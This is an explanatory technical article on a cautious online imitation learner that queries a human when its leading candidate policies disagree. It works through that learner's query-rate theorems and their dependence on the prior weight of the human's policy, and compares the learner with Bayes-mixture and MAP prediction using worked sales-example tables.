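# How often a cautious AI imitator must ask its human: query bounds and the prior weight of the human's policy

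## What is an imitator that asks when unsure, and what is the prior weight of a policy?

Imitation learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program learns a task, such as driving a car or answering a company's customers, by copying a demonstrator, usually a human who already does the task well. The program usually studies demonstrations first and then works alone. In a smaller line of research, the program keeps learning while it works. At each moment it either acts by itself or hands the decision back to the human, and it should hand back fewer decisions as it learns. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2022) gives a general mathematical treatment of this idea. Its imitator keeps many candidate models of the human and asks the human when the leading models make different predictions.

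Their theorems bound how much such an imitator asks, and the bound depends heavily on the probability the imitator assigned to the correct model of the human before seeing the human do anything.

### A world without resets

Imitation is harder than labelling photographs because a program's actions, unlike labels, influence what it encounters next. According to *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018), a small early error may carry the learner into a state that the expert never demonstrated, where it makes further mistakes.

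Theorists long handled this by assuming that the learner goes through a series of episodes, each starting afresh with no damage carried over from the last. A driving program, for example, would get a new car after every crash. Good simulators can sometimes supply restarts that the real world doesn't, but Cohen and colleagues give the example of a sales representative at a software company who deals with clients by email. Nobody can restart a relationship with a client, and no simulator would anticipate everything that clients want.

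So their setting has no restarts, not even for training. At each time step, either the imitator or the demonstrator chooses one action from a finite set, and the environment returns an observation, such as the client's next email. A *query* is a step at which the imitator lets the demonstrator choose. The *history* is everything done and observed so far, including who chose each action. A *policy* gives the probability of each action after each possible history. The *true policy*, π^d, is the demonstrator's actual policy.

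This notion of a policy is broad. Since the rule may depend on the whole history, it can describe a person whose habits drift over the years or who still remembers a client's rudeness from last spring. Since it assigns probabilities to actions, it can also describe a person who does not always act the same way in the same circumstances.

The imitator learns about the human demonstrator only from the steps where it queries, because an action it picks itself is no evidence of what the human would have done. Each query therefore provides both a trustworthy action for the current step and data for later ones.

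### Prior weight and posterior weight

The imitator starts with a list of candidate policies. The list may be infinite, as long as its entries can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. Each policy has a *prior weight* w, which is the probability the imitator assigns, before seeing any data, that this policy is the demonstrator's. The weights are all above zero and sum to one.

The imitator updates the policies' weights by Bayes' rule after each query and at no other time. It multiplies each policy's weight by the probability that the policy gave to the action the demonstrator chose, then rescales the results to sum to one. The new weights are called *posterior weights*.

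A sales imitator might have three candidate policies, A, B and C, with prior weights of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. It can either offer a discount or hold the price. A client asks for a lower price, and the imitator queries the human, who offers a discount. Policy A gave that action a probability of 0.4, while B and C each gave it 0.6.

| Policy | Prior weight | Probability of a discount | Product | Posterior weight |
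|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.4 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| B | 0.25 | 0.6 | 0.15 | 0.30 |
| C | 0.25 | 0.6 | 0.15 | 0.30 |

The products sum to 0.50, and dividing each by 0.50 gives the last column. Policy A still has the largest weight, but by a smaller margin. B and C both gained weight, but the query didn't distinguish them because they gave the discount the same probability. Their weights will stay equal until a case comes up on which they differ.

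### Two ways to predict from the same weights

Now a second client writes, and the three policies diverge. Given this longer history, A offers a discount with probability 0.9, B with probability 0.2 and C with probability 0.1. There are two standard ways to turn these probabilities into a prediction of what the human would do.

The *Bayes mixture* averages all the policies' predictions, weighted by posterior. It gives the discount a probability of 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.45, and holding the price 0.55. The *MAP prediction* (for "maximum a posteriori") uses only the policy with the largest posterior weight, which is A, so it gives the discount 0.9. Given the same evidence, an imitator that took the more likely action would hold the price under the Bayes mixture and offer the discount under MAP.

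Mitchell's textbook chapter *Bayesian Learning* makes the same point with the same posterior weights, for a program that sorts items into positive and negative, and adds that no other method with the same hypotheses and prior knowledge can beat the weighted vote on average. Practitioners still mostly use MAP, because averaging over every candidate takes a lot of computation. Poland and Hutter (2005), in *Asymptotics of Discrete MDL for Online Prediction*, observe that people are in effect approximating MAP when they fit one neural network, with a suitable penalty against overfitting, and predict with that network alone.

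### How a program of L bits gets a weight of about 2^-L

A designer can set the prior weights by hand when there are three candidates, but not when the list is infinite. Equal weights don't work either, because infinitely many equal weights above zero add up to infinity. Bayes' rule doesn't determine the weights. Hutter (2007) points out in *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation* that the Bayesian framework leaves open both which models go on the list and what weight each one gets.

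Researchers in this field usually give simpler policies more prior weight and measure simplicity by *description length*, the number of bits L needed to specify a policy in some chosen language. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (Rathmanner and Hutter, 2011) illustrates the idea with two thousand-digit numbers. One is all 9s and can be printed by a line of code, while the other is random, so the shortest program for it has to contain more or less all of its digits. Similarly, "always hold the price" is a very short program, while a salesperson's separate understanding with each of several hundred clients is a long one.

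A *simplicity prior* then sets w at about 2^-L, the chance of producing exactly that program by flipping a fair coin once for each of its L bits. Each additional bit halves the weight. A 20-bit policy starts with a weight of about one in a million, and a 1,000-bit policy with about one in 10^301.

Kraft's inequality, a result from coding theory, guarantees that even infinitely many such weights sum to at most one, provided no program in the language is the beginning of another. An endless sequence of coin flips, written as 0s and 1s, begins with a given L-bit program with probability 2^-L. No sequence can begin with two different programs, because one of them would then be the beginning of the other, so these probabilities sum to at most one. If the weights sum to less than one, the designer divides each by their sum. For example, if the programs for policies A, B and C are 0, 10 and 11,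 their lengths are one, two and two bits, and their weights are 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4.

A weight can also be converted into a description length. Poland and Hutter assign a length of −log2 w bits to any weight w, whatever its origin. This is why MAP is also called two-part MDL (for "minimum description length"). The policy with the largest posterior weight is the one that needs the fewest bits in total, adding the bits for the policy to the bits for the data given the policy. After the first client, A needs 1 + 1.32 = 2.32 bits, while B and C need 2 + 0.74 = 2.74 bits each, so A has the largest posterior weight.

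Cohen and colleagues offer a prior of this kind as their main example. Their list consists of all programs that compute a policy or, to keep the imitator itself computable, all that do so in linear time. They concede that program lengths depend on the programming language and that there is no clear standard for choosing one. Rathmanner and Hutter set out the usual reply, which is that an interpreter can translate between any two reasonable languages, so changing the language lengthens a description by at most the length of the interpreter. This is less reassuring for weights than for description lengths, because a policy's weight falls exponentially as its description gets longer. An interpreter of 100 bits can cut the weight by a factor of 2^100.

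### The true policy has to be on the list

*Realizability* is the assumption that the true policy is among the policies considered, so its prior weight is above zero. This assumption is needed because each query updates a weight by multiplying it, and a weight that starts at zero stays at zero. Rathmanner and Hutter conclude that a reasoner must give every hypothesis it considers possible some positive weight, however small.

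With a simplicity prior over all programs, realizability means that some program computes the human's action probabilities. With the linear-time list, that program must also be fast. Cohen and colleagues assume realizability throughout, though they accept that it is infeasible in many real contexts.

### Why ask instead of guessing

Suppose that C is the true policy, so the human would offer the second client the discount 10% of the time. An imitator that drew its action from the Bayes mixture would offer it 45% of the time, and one that drew from the MAP prediction would offer it 90% of the time. Neither prediction is unreasonable, because one observed action is not enough to identify the policy being copied. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) argues more generally that in a novel situation, a Bayesian imitator has to leave meaningful probability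 on many actions that the demonstrator would never take, because it does not know enough to rule them out. That uncertainty is appropriate in a forecast, but a program that acts on the forecast will sometimes take those actions.

The damage may last if the world does not restart after each episode. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, remark that a self-driving car cannot make up for a crash by driving superbly later. They reduce the problem to a case they call "Heaven or Hell", in which one of two actions brings high reward forever, the other brings low reward forever, and the agent cannot tell in advance which is which. On its own, the agent can learn this only by choosing, and the choice is final. A mentor who knows the answer can tell the agent in one reply.

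A human who must answer every question might as well do the job. But Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) proved in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* that, in general, an algorithm either queries its mentor constantly or is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe. They also showed that an algorithm can avoid both outcomes when the mentor's policy comes from a class that a program could learn if mistakes were harmless. Asking rarely and safely therefore requires some restriction on what the human might be like, and for a Bayesian imitator the prior weights provide it.

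The cautious imitator of *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* gives each action the lowest probability that any of its leading policies gives it, and queries the human with the remaining probability. Cohen and colleagues tested it on an invented travel agency with three clients. For each client, the human decides on four yes-or-no features of a restaurant, such as whether it should have a Michelin star, and says yes to each feature with a probability of 1/3, 2/3 or 1. That makes twelve settings with three possible values each, or 531,441 candidate policies. A client quits once the recommendations have clearly strayed from the client's tastes. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps, the imitator queried about 487 times per run on average, and no client quit. Roughly three steps in eight call for a recommendation, so the human made about 4 percent of the recommendations.

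Splitting the prior equally over those 531,441 policies gives the true one a weight of about 2^-19, the weight of a 19-bit program. A real person's way of working takes more than 19 bits to describe. Doubling the description to 38 bits would double the amount of asking if asking grows in proportion to description length, but would multiply it by more than 500,000 if asking grows in proportion to 1/w. Whether an imitator of this kind could ever be practical therefore depends on how the amount of asking changes with w.

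## What does the theorem on limited querying prove?

The theorem that Cohen and colleagues proved allows the imitator to go on asking forever, though less and less often, and its limit on querying grows exponentially with the description length of the human's policy. This is weaker than the common summary of the result, which is that the imitator asks finitely many questions, in proportion to that description length.

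### One step of the cautious imitator

At each step the imitator has a history and a posterior weight for every policy on its list. It then proceeds as follows.

1. It ranks the policies by posterior weight, largest first, breaking ties arbitrarily.
2. It forms the *top set*, the policies it will heed. It goes down the ranking and keeps a running total of the weights. A policy enters the top set if its own weight is at least α times the running total, with its own weight included. The *caution parameter* α is a number above 0 and no greater than 1, which the designer fixes in advance.
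3. For each action, it finds the lowest probability that any policy in the top set gives to that action. It takes the action on its own with exactly that probability.
4. These lowest probabilities usually sum to less than one. The remainder is the *query probability*, θ. With probability θ the imitator lets the human choose the action, and it updates the weights on what the human does.

After its first client, the sales imitator from the earlier example gives policies A, B and C posterior weights of 0.40, 0.30 and 0.30. C is the human's true policy. A second client asks for a lower price, and the designer has set α at 0.2.

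| Policy | Posterior weight | Running total | Weight ÷ running total | Probability of a discount | Probability of holding the price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.40 | 0.40 | 1.00 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.43 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| C | 0.30 | 1.00 | 0.30 | 0.1 | 0.9 |

All three ratios exceed 0.2, so all three policies are in the top set. The lowest probability for the discount is 0.1 (from C), and the lowest for holding the price is also 0.1 (from A). The imitator therefore offers the discount or holds the price on its own with probability 0.1 each, and queries with probability 0.8.

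When it queries, the human offers the discount 10 percent of the time, so the client's overall chance of a discount is 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.18. That chance would have been 0.10 with the human working alone, 0.45 under the Bayes mixture, and 0.90 under the MAP prediction.

Suppose the imitator queries and the human holds the price. Bayes' rule moves the weights to about 0.07 for A, 0.44 for B and 0.49 for C. Policy A drops out because it has only 7 percent of the running total. If a third client poses the same choice, and B and C give the same probabilities as before, the lowest probabilities are 0.1 for the discount and 0.8 for holding the price. One informative answer has therefore cut the query probability from 0.8 to 0.1.

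The imitator queries the human when its leading policies disagree, not simply because the human acts randomly. If every policy in the top set gave the discount a probability of 0.5, the lowest probabilities for offering and not offering it would sum to one, and the imitator would choose between them at random without asking the human.

A smaller α admits more policies. Each added policy can lower the minimum for an action but never raise it, so the imitator asks more. With α at 0.5, only A would qualify in the table above, and the imitator would follow the MAP prediction and never ask. The top set holds at most 1/α policies. The policy in tenth place, for example, has at most a tenth of the running total, because each of the nine above it weighs at least as much.

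Even if the list included only linear-time programs, the imitator would have to keep weights for an enormous number of them. In a 2024 paper on reinforcement learning, Cohen and colleagues call the imitator intractable and leave open how to approximate it.

### What the theorem bounds

Write θ_t for the query probability at step t, |A| for the number of available actions, and w for the prior weight of the true policy. Theorem 1 of Cohen and colleagues then reads:

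E[ θ_0³ + θ_1³ + θ_2³ + … ] ≤ |A| · α^-3 · (24/w + 12)

The E on the left is the expected value, which averages over all the randomness in the run, including the human's choices, the environment's responses and the imitator's own random draws. The sum covers all time. The right-hand side, which we call S, contains no term for the environment, so the limit is the same whether the imitator answers emails from three clients or three million, as long as |A|, α and w are the same.

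In the sales example there are two actions, α is 0.2 and w is 1/4, so S is 2 × 125 × 108 = 27,000.

Because the sum is finite, its terms must tend to zero, and so must the query probability. The theorem also limits the expected number of steps with a high query probability. Each step with θ at 0.5 or more adds at least 0.125 to the sum of cubes, so the expected number of such steps is at most 8S. For steps with θ at 0.1 or more, the limit is 1,000S.

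The expected number of queries, though, is the sum of the θs, not of their cubes. Cubing a θ between zero and one makes it smaller, and small values shrink proportionally more. A step with a 10 percent chance of a query adds 0.1 to the expected number of queries and 0.001 to the sum of cubes. A thousand such steps produce a hundred queries on average and use up only one unit of S.

The proof first bounds the squares of the disagreements on steps where the imitator sees the human act. This happens only with probability θ, which adds another factor of θ and produces the cube.

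### Summable cubes and endless queries

Suppose the query probability at step t were t^(-1/2), counting from step 1. It would be 1 at the first step, 0.1 at the hundredth and 0.001 at the millionth. Its cubes, t^(-3/2), sum to about 2.6 over all time. Since α and w are at most one, S is at least 36 times the number of available actions, so this schedule satisfies Theorem 1 for any choice of α and w.

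However, the expected number of queries by step T is close to 2√T, which grows without bound. It is about 200 by step 10,000 and about 2,000 by step 1,000,000. The next table compares this schedule with three others.

| Query probability at step t | Sum of cubes over all time | Expected queries in the first million steps | Expected queries over all time |
|---|---|---|---|
| t^-2 | 1.02 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
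| t^-1 | 1.20 | 14.4 | infinite |
| t^(-1/2) | 2.61 | 1,999 | infinite |
| t^(-1/3) | infinite | 14,999 | infinite |

Theorem 1 rules out only the last row.

Cohen and colleagues write that the bound "allows infinite querying", though the frequency must fall. In the abstract, they claim only that queries "rapidly diminish in frequency". In 2024, they again described the result as a finite sum of cubes and listed the continuing need for a human as a possible drawback.

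The number of queries is finite in the special case where every policy on the list is *deterministic*, meaning that it gives one action a probability of 1 after each history. At each step, θ is then 0 if the top policies all give the same action a probability of 1, and 1 if they don't. Cubing changes neither number, so the sum of cubes equals the number of queries, and S limits it directly.

Cohen pointed out this gap in the online discussion of *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, the 2021 post that announced the paper. Another participant had sketched an argument for deterministic humans and expected it to extend easily to random ones. Cohen was less sure, because a sequence of probabilities can tend to zero and still have an infinite sum, while a sequence of zeros and ones that tends to zero must have a finite sum. Real people do not act identically each time, so an argument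 that covers only deterministic humans has limited use for imitating them.

None of this shows that the imitator actually asks forever. The schedule t^(-1/2) is an invented sequence, not the record of a run, and although Theorem 1 doesn't exclude it, some sharper argument might.

The theorem also does not determine when the queries come. A *rival model* is a false policy that agrees with the true one on the data so far but departs from it later. It can remain in the top set for years without causing a query, since until it departs it gives the same probabilities as the true policy. When it departs, θ jumps and the human gets a query after a long silence, so a year without queries is no evidence that they have ended. In the discussion of *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, Cohen says that queries become infrequent but remain "well-timed".

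### A limit on queries by a given time

Theorem 1 does imply a limit on the expected number of queries in the first T steps. The cube of an average is never larger than the average of the cubes. (For the numbers 0 and 1, the average is 0.5 and its cube is 0.125, while the average of the cubes is 0.5.) Let m be the average query probability over the first T steps, again averaged over chance events. The cubes sum to at most S, so their average is at most S/T. Then m³ ≤ S/T, and the expected number of queries, which is T times m, satisfies:

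expected queries by step T ≤ S^(1/3) · T^(2/3)

Cohen and colleagues derive this inequality on the way to Theorem 4. (Their outline of the proof of Theorem 5 gives the growth as t², which must be a slip, since an imitator cannot query more than t times in t steps and the proof itself uses t^(2/3).)

So the share of steps that need the human is at most (S/T)^(1/3). This limit goes to zero slowly, since the imitator has to run a thousand times as long to cut it by a factor of ten. The sum of cubes alone gives no better limit, because for any single T larger than S, a constant query probability of (S/T)^(1/3) up to step T and zero afterwards would make the cubes sum to exactly S and meet the limit.

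The imitator queries at most once per step, so the theorem's limit adds no information until T exceeds S. In the sales example S is 27,000, so the theorem places no further restriction on the number of queries in the first 27,000 steps. After 27 million steps it guarantees an average of no more than 2.7 million queries, or 10 percent of steps. These numbers are large for an imitator with three candidate policies, two of which already agree fairly closely after a second answer. They are large more because the proof is conservative than because the imitator is likely to query that often. In the restaurant simulation, the human answered far fewer questions than the theorem permits.

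### Why the true policy stays in the top set

Querying rarely has little value on its own. An imitator with α set to 1 follows only the policy with the largest weight, so its query probability θ is always zero. It satisfies Theorem 1, but that policy may not be the human's. An imitator that always queried would match the human exactly but save no labour. The cautious imitator is interesting because it queries less and less while the true policy continues to influence every action it takes.

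Theorem 2 provides the second part. With probability at least 1 − α/w, the true policy is in the top set at every step. If α is a hundredth of w, this probability is at least 99 percent.

The proof tracks the *inverse posterior weight* of the true policy, which is 1 divided by its posterior weight. This starts at 1/w, where w is the policy's prior weight. It rises when the human's actions make the true policy look less likely and falls when they make it look more likely. The proof relies on the fact that it never rises on average.

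The sales example shows why. Before the second client, C has a weight of 0.30, and its inverse is 3.33. If the imitator acts on its own, the weights stay as they are. If it queries, there are two possibilities:

- The human offers the discount, which happens with probability 0.1. The weight of C falls to 0.067, and the inverse rises to 15.
- The human holds the price, which happens with probability 0.9. The weight of C rises to 0.491, and the inverse falls to 2.04.

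The average of the new inverse is 0.1 × 15 + 0.9 × 2.04, which is 3.33 again. Evidence against the truth raises the inverse a lot, but it is rare enough that the average stays the same.

In general, the inverse of the true policy's posterior weight does not rise on average when the human acts. Let v be the current posterior weight of the true policy, m(a) the probability that the Bayes mixture gives to action a, and π^d(a) the probability that the human takes it. If the human takes action a, Bayes' rule multiplies v by π^d(a)/m(a), so the new inverse is m(a)/(v · π^d(a)). Weighting this by π^d(a) gives action a's contribution to the average, m(a)/v. The mixture's probabilities sum to one, so the contributions sum to 1/v, the old inverse, if the mixture gives probability only to actions the human might take. Actions the human never takes contribute nothing, so the average falls if the mixture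 gives them any probability.

A *supermartingale* is a quantity that never rises on average, such as a gambler's fortune in a fair casino. Suppose a gambler who never borrows arrives with $4 and plans to leave on reaching $400. Because the games are fair, the gambler takes home at most $4 on average. If the chance of reaching $400 were above 4/400, or 1 percent, those wins alone would bring the average above $4. The chance is therefore at most 1 percent, however long the gambler plays. Ville's inequality is the general form of this argument.

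For the imitator, the fortune is the inverse of the true policy's posterior weight. It starts at 1/w, so the chance that it ever reaches 1/α is at most (1/w)/(1/α) = α/w. As long as it stays below 1/α, the true policy's posterior weight is above α. The running total never exceeds one, so any policy with a weight above α is in the top set.

The argument does not assume that the human behaves consistently over time, that the environment has any regularity, or that queries come at representative moments. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, use the same supermartingale to put an upper limit on the probability that an AI system's proposed action would cause harm.

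Theorem 2 keeps the truth among the learner's candidates but does not guarantee that the learner will identify it. If the data are independent draws from one fixed distribution, the posterior weight of the truth tends to one, and the learner eventually identifies it. An imitator's data are not independent draws, because each email depends on those before it. Bengio and colleagues give an example in which the data are not independent draws from one fixed distribution and the weight of the truth need not approach one.

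Two policies that give the same probabilities on every history that comes up keep the same ratio of weights forever and never cause a query. The imitator can therefore stop asking without identifying which of its leading policies is the true one, as long as they agree on what to do next.

### The fourth power

Theorem 1 holds for any α, but Theorem 2 is vacuous unless α is below w. Cohen and colleagues recommend setting α a few orders of magnitude below w. The designer doesn't know the true policy, so they have to estimate w. The need to keep α below w largely determines how the limit on querying depends on the prior weight.

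Let δ be the largest chance of losing the true policy that the designer will accept. Theorem 2 then calls for an α of δw. Putting this into Theorem 1 gives:

S = |A| · (δw)^-3 · (24/w + 12) ≈ 24 · |A| · δ^-3 · w^-4

One power of 1/w was already in the bound, and the other three come from α, which the designer has to lower along with w. Under a simplicity prior, where w is about 2^-L for a policy of L bits, the last factor is 2^(4L), so each additional bit in the description of the human's policy multiplies S by 16.

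For the 19-bit policy of the restaurant simulation, doubling the description to 38 bits therefore multiplies S by 2^76, or about 7.6 × 10^22.

The problem also arises in small cases. In the sales example, α was 0.2 and w was 0.25, so Theorem 2 guaranteed only a 20 percent chance that the true policy would always stay in the top set. To raise this to 99 percent, the designer has to lower α to 0.0025, which raises S from 27,000 to about 14 billion. For roughly the first 14 billion steps, the limit on expected queries is then no lower than the number of steps, so the imitator could ask at every step without exceeding it.

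The limit on queries by a fixed time T contains only the cube root of S, so it grows more slowly, as w^(-4/3), or 2^(4L/3). This growth is still exponential in L, and the limit is informative only when T exceeds S.

Cohen and colleagues call the fourth-power dependence disappointing and a weakness of their approach. They found only a roundabout proof, are unsure whether the cubic dependence on α can be improved, and think stronger results may hold without further assumptions. S is an upper bound on how much the imitator might ask, so the actual number of queries could grow much more slowly than S.

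### What the human gets in return

Theorems 3, 4 and 5 compare the imitator with the human it copies. All three contain S and apply while the true policy is in the top set.

They rest on a consequence of taking minimums. When the true policy is in the top set, the probability that the imitator takes an action on its own is at most the human's probability for that action. Queries add at most θ times the human's probability, so the total probability of any action is at most (1 + θ) times what it would have been with the human in charge. The second client in the sales example reaches this limit, since θ was 0.8 and the chance of a discount was 0.18, which is 1.8 times the human's 0.10.

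Theorem 3 shows that the imitator's own action probabilities converge to the human's. At each step, the imitator's probability for every action is at or below the human's, and the differences over all actions sum to exactly θ. The cubes of these sums therefore have a finite total over all time, at most S/(1 − α/w) on average. Cohen and colleagues regard this as the result that justifies calling the program an imitator, since earlier theory gave little reason to think that imitators could exist in a world without restarts.

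Small errors at each step could still add up to a very different course of events. Theorem 4 limits this accumulation if the setting is *fair*, meaning that the human and the environment respond to what the imitator does and not to the record of who chose it. A client who treats an offer differently after learning that a program made it would break this condition.

Theorem 4 measures the difference between the two courses of events by their *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, or KL divergence. Suppose an observer sees t steps of actions and observations and wants to know whether the imitator or the human was in charge. If it was the imitator, the KL divergence is the average amount of evidence for this in the record. The theorem bounds the divergence by S^(1/3) · t^(2/3), apart from corrections that are small when α is far below w. The evidence per step therefore goes to zero as t grows, although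 the bound on the total keeps growing. In the discussion of *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, a participant asked how much data would bring the divergence down to a chosen small value, and Cohen replied that no amount of data would bring the bound to zero.

Theorem 5 shows that if the human would almost never cause a particular bad event, such as the loss of every client in one week, the imitator is unlikely to cause it either. Cohen and colleagues stress that this holds however bad the event is, whereas earlier guarantees for imitators assumed that losses were bounded. But the bound is weak. As the event's probability under the human approaches zero, the limit on its probability under the imitator shrinks towards zero only as an inverse power of the logarithm of the human's probability.

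The theorem's limit on an event's probability falls below 1, and so becomes informative, only when the human's own probability for the event is below e^-x. Here x is S^(1/3) · t^(2/3), the same quantity that limits the expected number of queries. The threshold is this low because each step can multiply the event's probability by up to 1 + θ, and these factors compound over a long run of queries. In the sales example with α at 0.2, x is 2.7 million after 27 million steps, so the event would have to be rarer than one in 10^1,000,000.

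Part of the trouble is that Theorem 1 limits θ only on average over all possible runs. A very unlikely event may happen only in runs where the imitator asks far more than usual, and the proof has to allow for that. In the same online discussion, a participant asked for a stronger guarantee, that the imitator's chance of a catastrophe should exceed the human's by no more than a small chosen percentage. Cohen thought the approach could achieve this but had not proved it, and was 75 percent confident that the gap was due to the proof technique rather than the algorithm.

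An action that the human has no chance of taking still has probability zero after multiplication by 1 + θ, so the imitator never takes it while the true policy is in the top set. This guarantee needs only Theorem 2 and a small enough α, and does not depend on S. Cohen and colleagues rely on it in 2024, when they propose the cautious imitator as a check on a more capable AI system. They would penalise that system for deviating from the imitator's probabilities, so anything the human would never do would carry an infinite penalty. The number of questions the human must answer to keep such a system running still depends on S, and therefore on the fourth power of 1/w.

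## Why does the bound grow with the inverse of the prior weight and not with its logarithm?

In 1978, Ray Solomonoff proved a bound proportional to description length for a learner that predicts with the Bayes mixture, sees every action the human takes and never has to act itself. The cautious imitator does not get this logarithmic bound because it considers each of its leading policies separately instead of averaging them.

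### A logarithm for the mixture

If the human answers every client and the learner only forecasts the answers, the learner's error at one step is the sum of the squared differences between the forecast and true probabilities of each action. With the second client of the sales example, the mixture gives the discount a probability of 0.45 and the human's policy C gives it 0.1, so the error is 0.35² + 0.35² = 0.245. This measure also counts errors about actions the human did not take, which Poland and Hutter consider essential for making decisions based on a forecast.

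Solomonoff's theorem limits the sum of these errors over all time:

E[ error at step 1 + error at step 2 + … ] ≤ ln(1/w)

Poland and Hutter, in *Convergence of Discrete MDL for Sequential Prediction*, state the logarithmic bound for any list of policies that contains the true one. To prove it, let P(h) be the probability that the true policy gives to h, the human's whole series of actions so far, and let M(h) be the probability that the mixture gives to h. M(h) is the sum of the probabilities that all the policies give to h, each multiplied by that policy's prior weight. The true policy, with prior weight w, contributes w · P(h), and no other contribution is negative, so M(h) is at least w · P(h). Therefore ln(P(h)/M(h)) is at most ln(1/w).

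The probability of a series is the product of the probabilities of its steps, so this logarithm is a sum with one term for each step. If the human offers the first client a discount and holds the price with the second, the terms are ln(0.6/0.5) = 0.18 and ln(0.9/0.55) = 0.49. They add up to 0.67, and the total cannot exceed ln 4, or 1.39, however many clients follow. Each step's term averages to the KL divergence between the human's policy and the mixture at that step. By a standard lemma, the KL divergence is at least as large as the squared error (for the second client, the divergence is 0.29 and the squared error is 0.245). So the squared errors also add up to at most ln(1/w) on average.

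The weights also explain the limit. Whenever the human acts, Bayes' rule multiplies the true policy's weight by the same ratio that appears inside the logarithm. Over the two clients, the weight of C rises from 0.25 to 0.49, a factor of 1.96, and ln 1.96 is 0.67. A weight cannot exceed one, so C's weight can grow by at most a factor of four, and the mixture can keep making errors only while the true policy's weight can still grow.

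Each extra bit in a policy's description adds about 0.69 to the limit, which is 13 for a 19-bit policy and 26 for a 38-bit policy. For a 1,000-bit policy, the mixture misjudges the probability of an action by more than 0.1 on an average of at most about 69,000 steps.

### What it costs to follow one policy

Poland and Hutter proved a similar theorem for MAP prediction, in which the learner follows the best single policy instead of the average. The total expected squared error is at most 1/w + ln(1/w). For a 19-bit policy, this bound is more than 500,000, compared with 13 for a learner that follows the average.

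We can see where the extra term comes from by scoring each policy as its prior weight times the probability it gives to the series so far. After the first client's discount, A has the highest score, 0.20. Plain MAP prediction would follow A, but Poland and Hutter's theorem is about a version that looks one step ahead. For each possible next action, this version takes the highest score any policy would have if the human took that action, and divides it by the current highest score.

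| Second client | Score of A | Score of B | Score of C | Highest ÷ 0.20 | After normalising |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discount | 0.180 | 0.030 | 0.015 | 0.900 | 0.57 |
| Hold the price | 0.020 | 0.120 | 0.135 | 0.675 | 0.43 |

The two results add up to 1.575, but probabilities must add up to 1. The sum is too large because A supplies the score for one action and C the score for the other. The learner therefore has to *normalise* the results by dividing both by 1.575.

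The learner's error therefore has two parts. For the unnormalised scores, the argument is the same as for the mixture. The highest score, R(h), is at least the true policy's own score, w · P(h), so the logarithms again add up to at most ln(1/w).

The second part is the logarithm of the number the learner divides by, here ln 1.575, added up over all steps. The logarithm of a number is never more than the number minus one, so it is enough to limit the excess over one. After a series h, the excess is

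(sum of R(h followed by a) over all actions a − R(h)) / R(h)

We average this over chance by weighting each series by its true probability P(h). The ratio P(h)/R(h) then multiplies the difference in the numerator, and this ratio can be as large as 1/w. If we replace it with 1/w everywhere, the remaining differences mostly cancel from one step to the next. The remainder is at most the sum of the highest scores over all series of a given length. That sum is at most one, because R(h) never exceeds M(h) and the mixture's probabilities sum to one. The second part is therefore at most 1/w.

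Both parts use the fact that P(h)/R(h) is at most 1/w. In the first part, the ratio is inside a logarithm, which shrinks it. In the second, it is a multiplier, so the bound grows in proportion to 1/w. The 2005 journal version gives a similar bound of 21/w for plain MAP prediction, without the look-ahead.

### A thousand policies that fail one at a time

A better proof could not remove the 1/w from the bound for MAP prediction. Poland and Hutter show this with an example, told here in terms of sales. The human always holds the price. The list has N deterministic policies, each with weight 1/N, and one of them is the true policy. The i-th of the N − 1 false policies holds the price for the first i − 1 clients and offers a discount to everyone from the i-th client on. Each of the first N − 1 clients therefore rules out exactly one false policy.

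With N at 1,000, the forecasts are as follows.

| Client | Policies not yet refuted | Mixture's probability of a discount | Probability under MAP with look-ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.5 |
| 500 | 501 | 0.002 | 0.5 |
| 990 | 11 | 0.091 | 0.5 |
| 999 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

All the surviving policies have the same score, 1/1,000. For each of the two actions, some surviving policy predicts it with certainty, so both actions get 0.5. The squared error is 0.5 for each of 999 clients, or 499.5 in total. This is about half of 1/w, so the bound is right up to a constant factor. The mixture's squared errors add up to 1.29, and their total stays below 1.3 however large N is.

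Both learners discard one false policy per client. A policy with a thousandth of the weight can shift the mixture's forecast by only a thousandth, but it can shift the forecast of MAP with look-ahead by a half, because its influence there depends only on whether its score ties with the best. Refuting it also leaves the highest score unchanged, so each of the 999 false policies has just as much influence when its turn comes.

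This example depends on policies that change their behaviour at a set time, but much simpler policies can produce the same growth. In 2005, Poland and Hutter considered a fair coin as the truth and N rival coins whose biases get closer and closer to fair. With equal weights, the total squared error of MAP prediction grows in proportion to N. They regard this as tolerable in practice, because the error at any one step soon becomes small and the total builds up over an extremely long time. In the first example, by contrast, the error stays at full size for about 1/w steps. Poland and Hutter add that MAP prediction can do exponentially better under suitable conditions on the policies and weights.

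### From MAP prediction to the cautious imitator

Cohen and colleagues build their proof of Theorem 1 on this result. They first consider a forecaster that averages over only the n policies with the largest posterior weights, which is MAP prediction when n is 1 and the Bayes mixture when n covers the whole list. They prove that its total expected squared error is at most 6/w + 3 for every n.

The normalising problem returns here, because the n best policies may differ for each possible next action. Their highest scores can then add up to too much, and the correction can be as large as 1/w, as before. The excess disappears only when the top n include every policy on the list. The proof has to work for every n, so it cannot use the logarithm.

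The imitator uses the lowest probability in the top set rather than any of these averages, so the proof needs a limit on each member's error, which it finds by subtraction. For the second client, the average of A and B gives the discount a probability of 0.60, and the average of all three policies gives it 0.45. C has 0.3 of the total weight, so its probability must be (0.45 − 0.7 × 0.60)/0.3 = 0.1. Dividing by 0.3 magnifies errors. If the average of all three were off by 0.01, the result for C would be off by 0.033.

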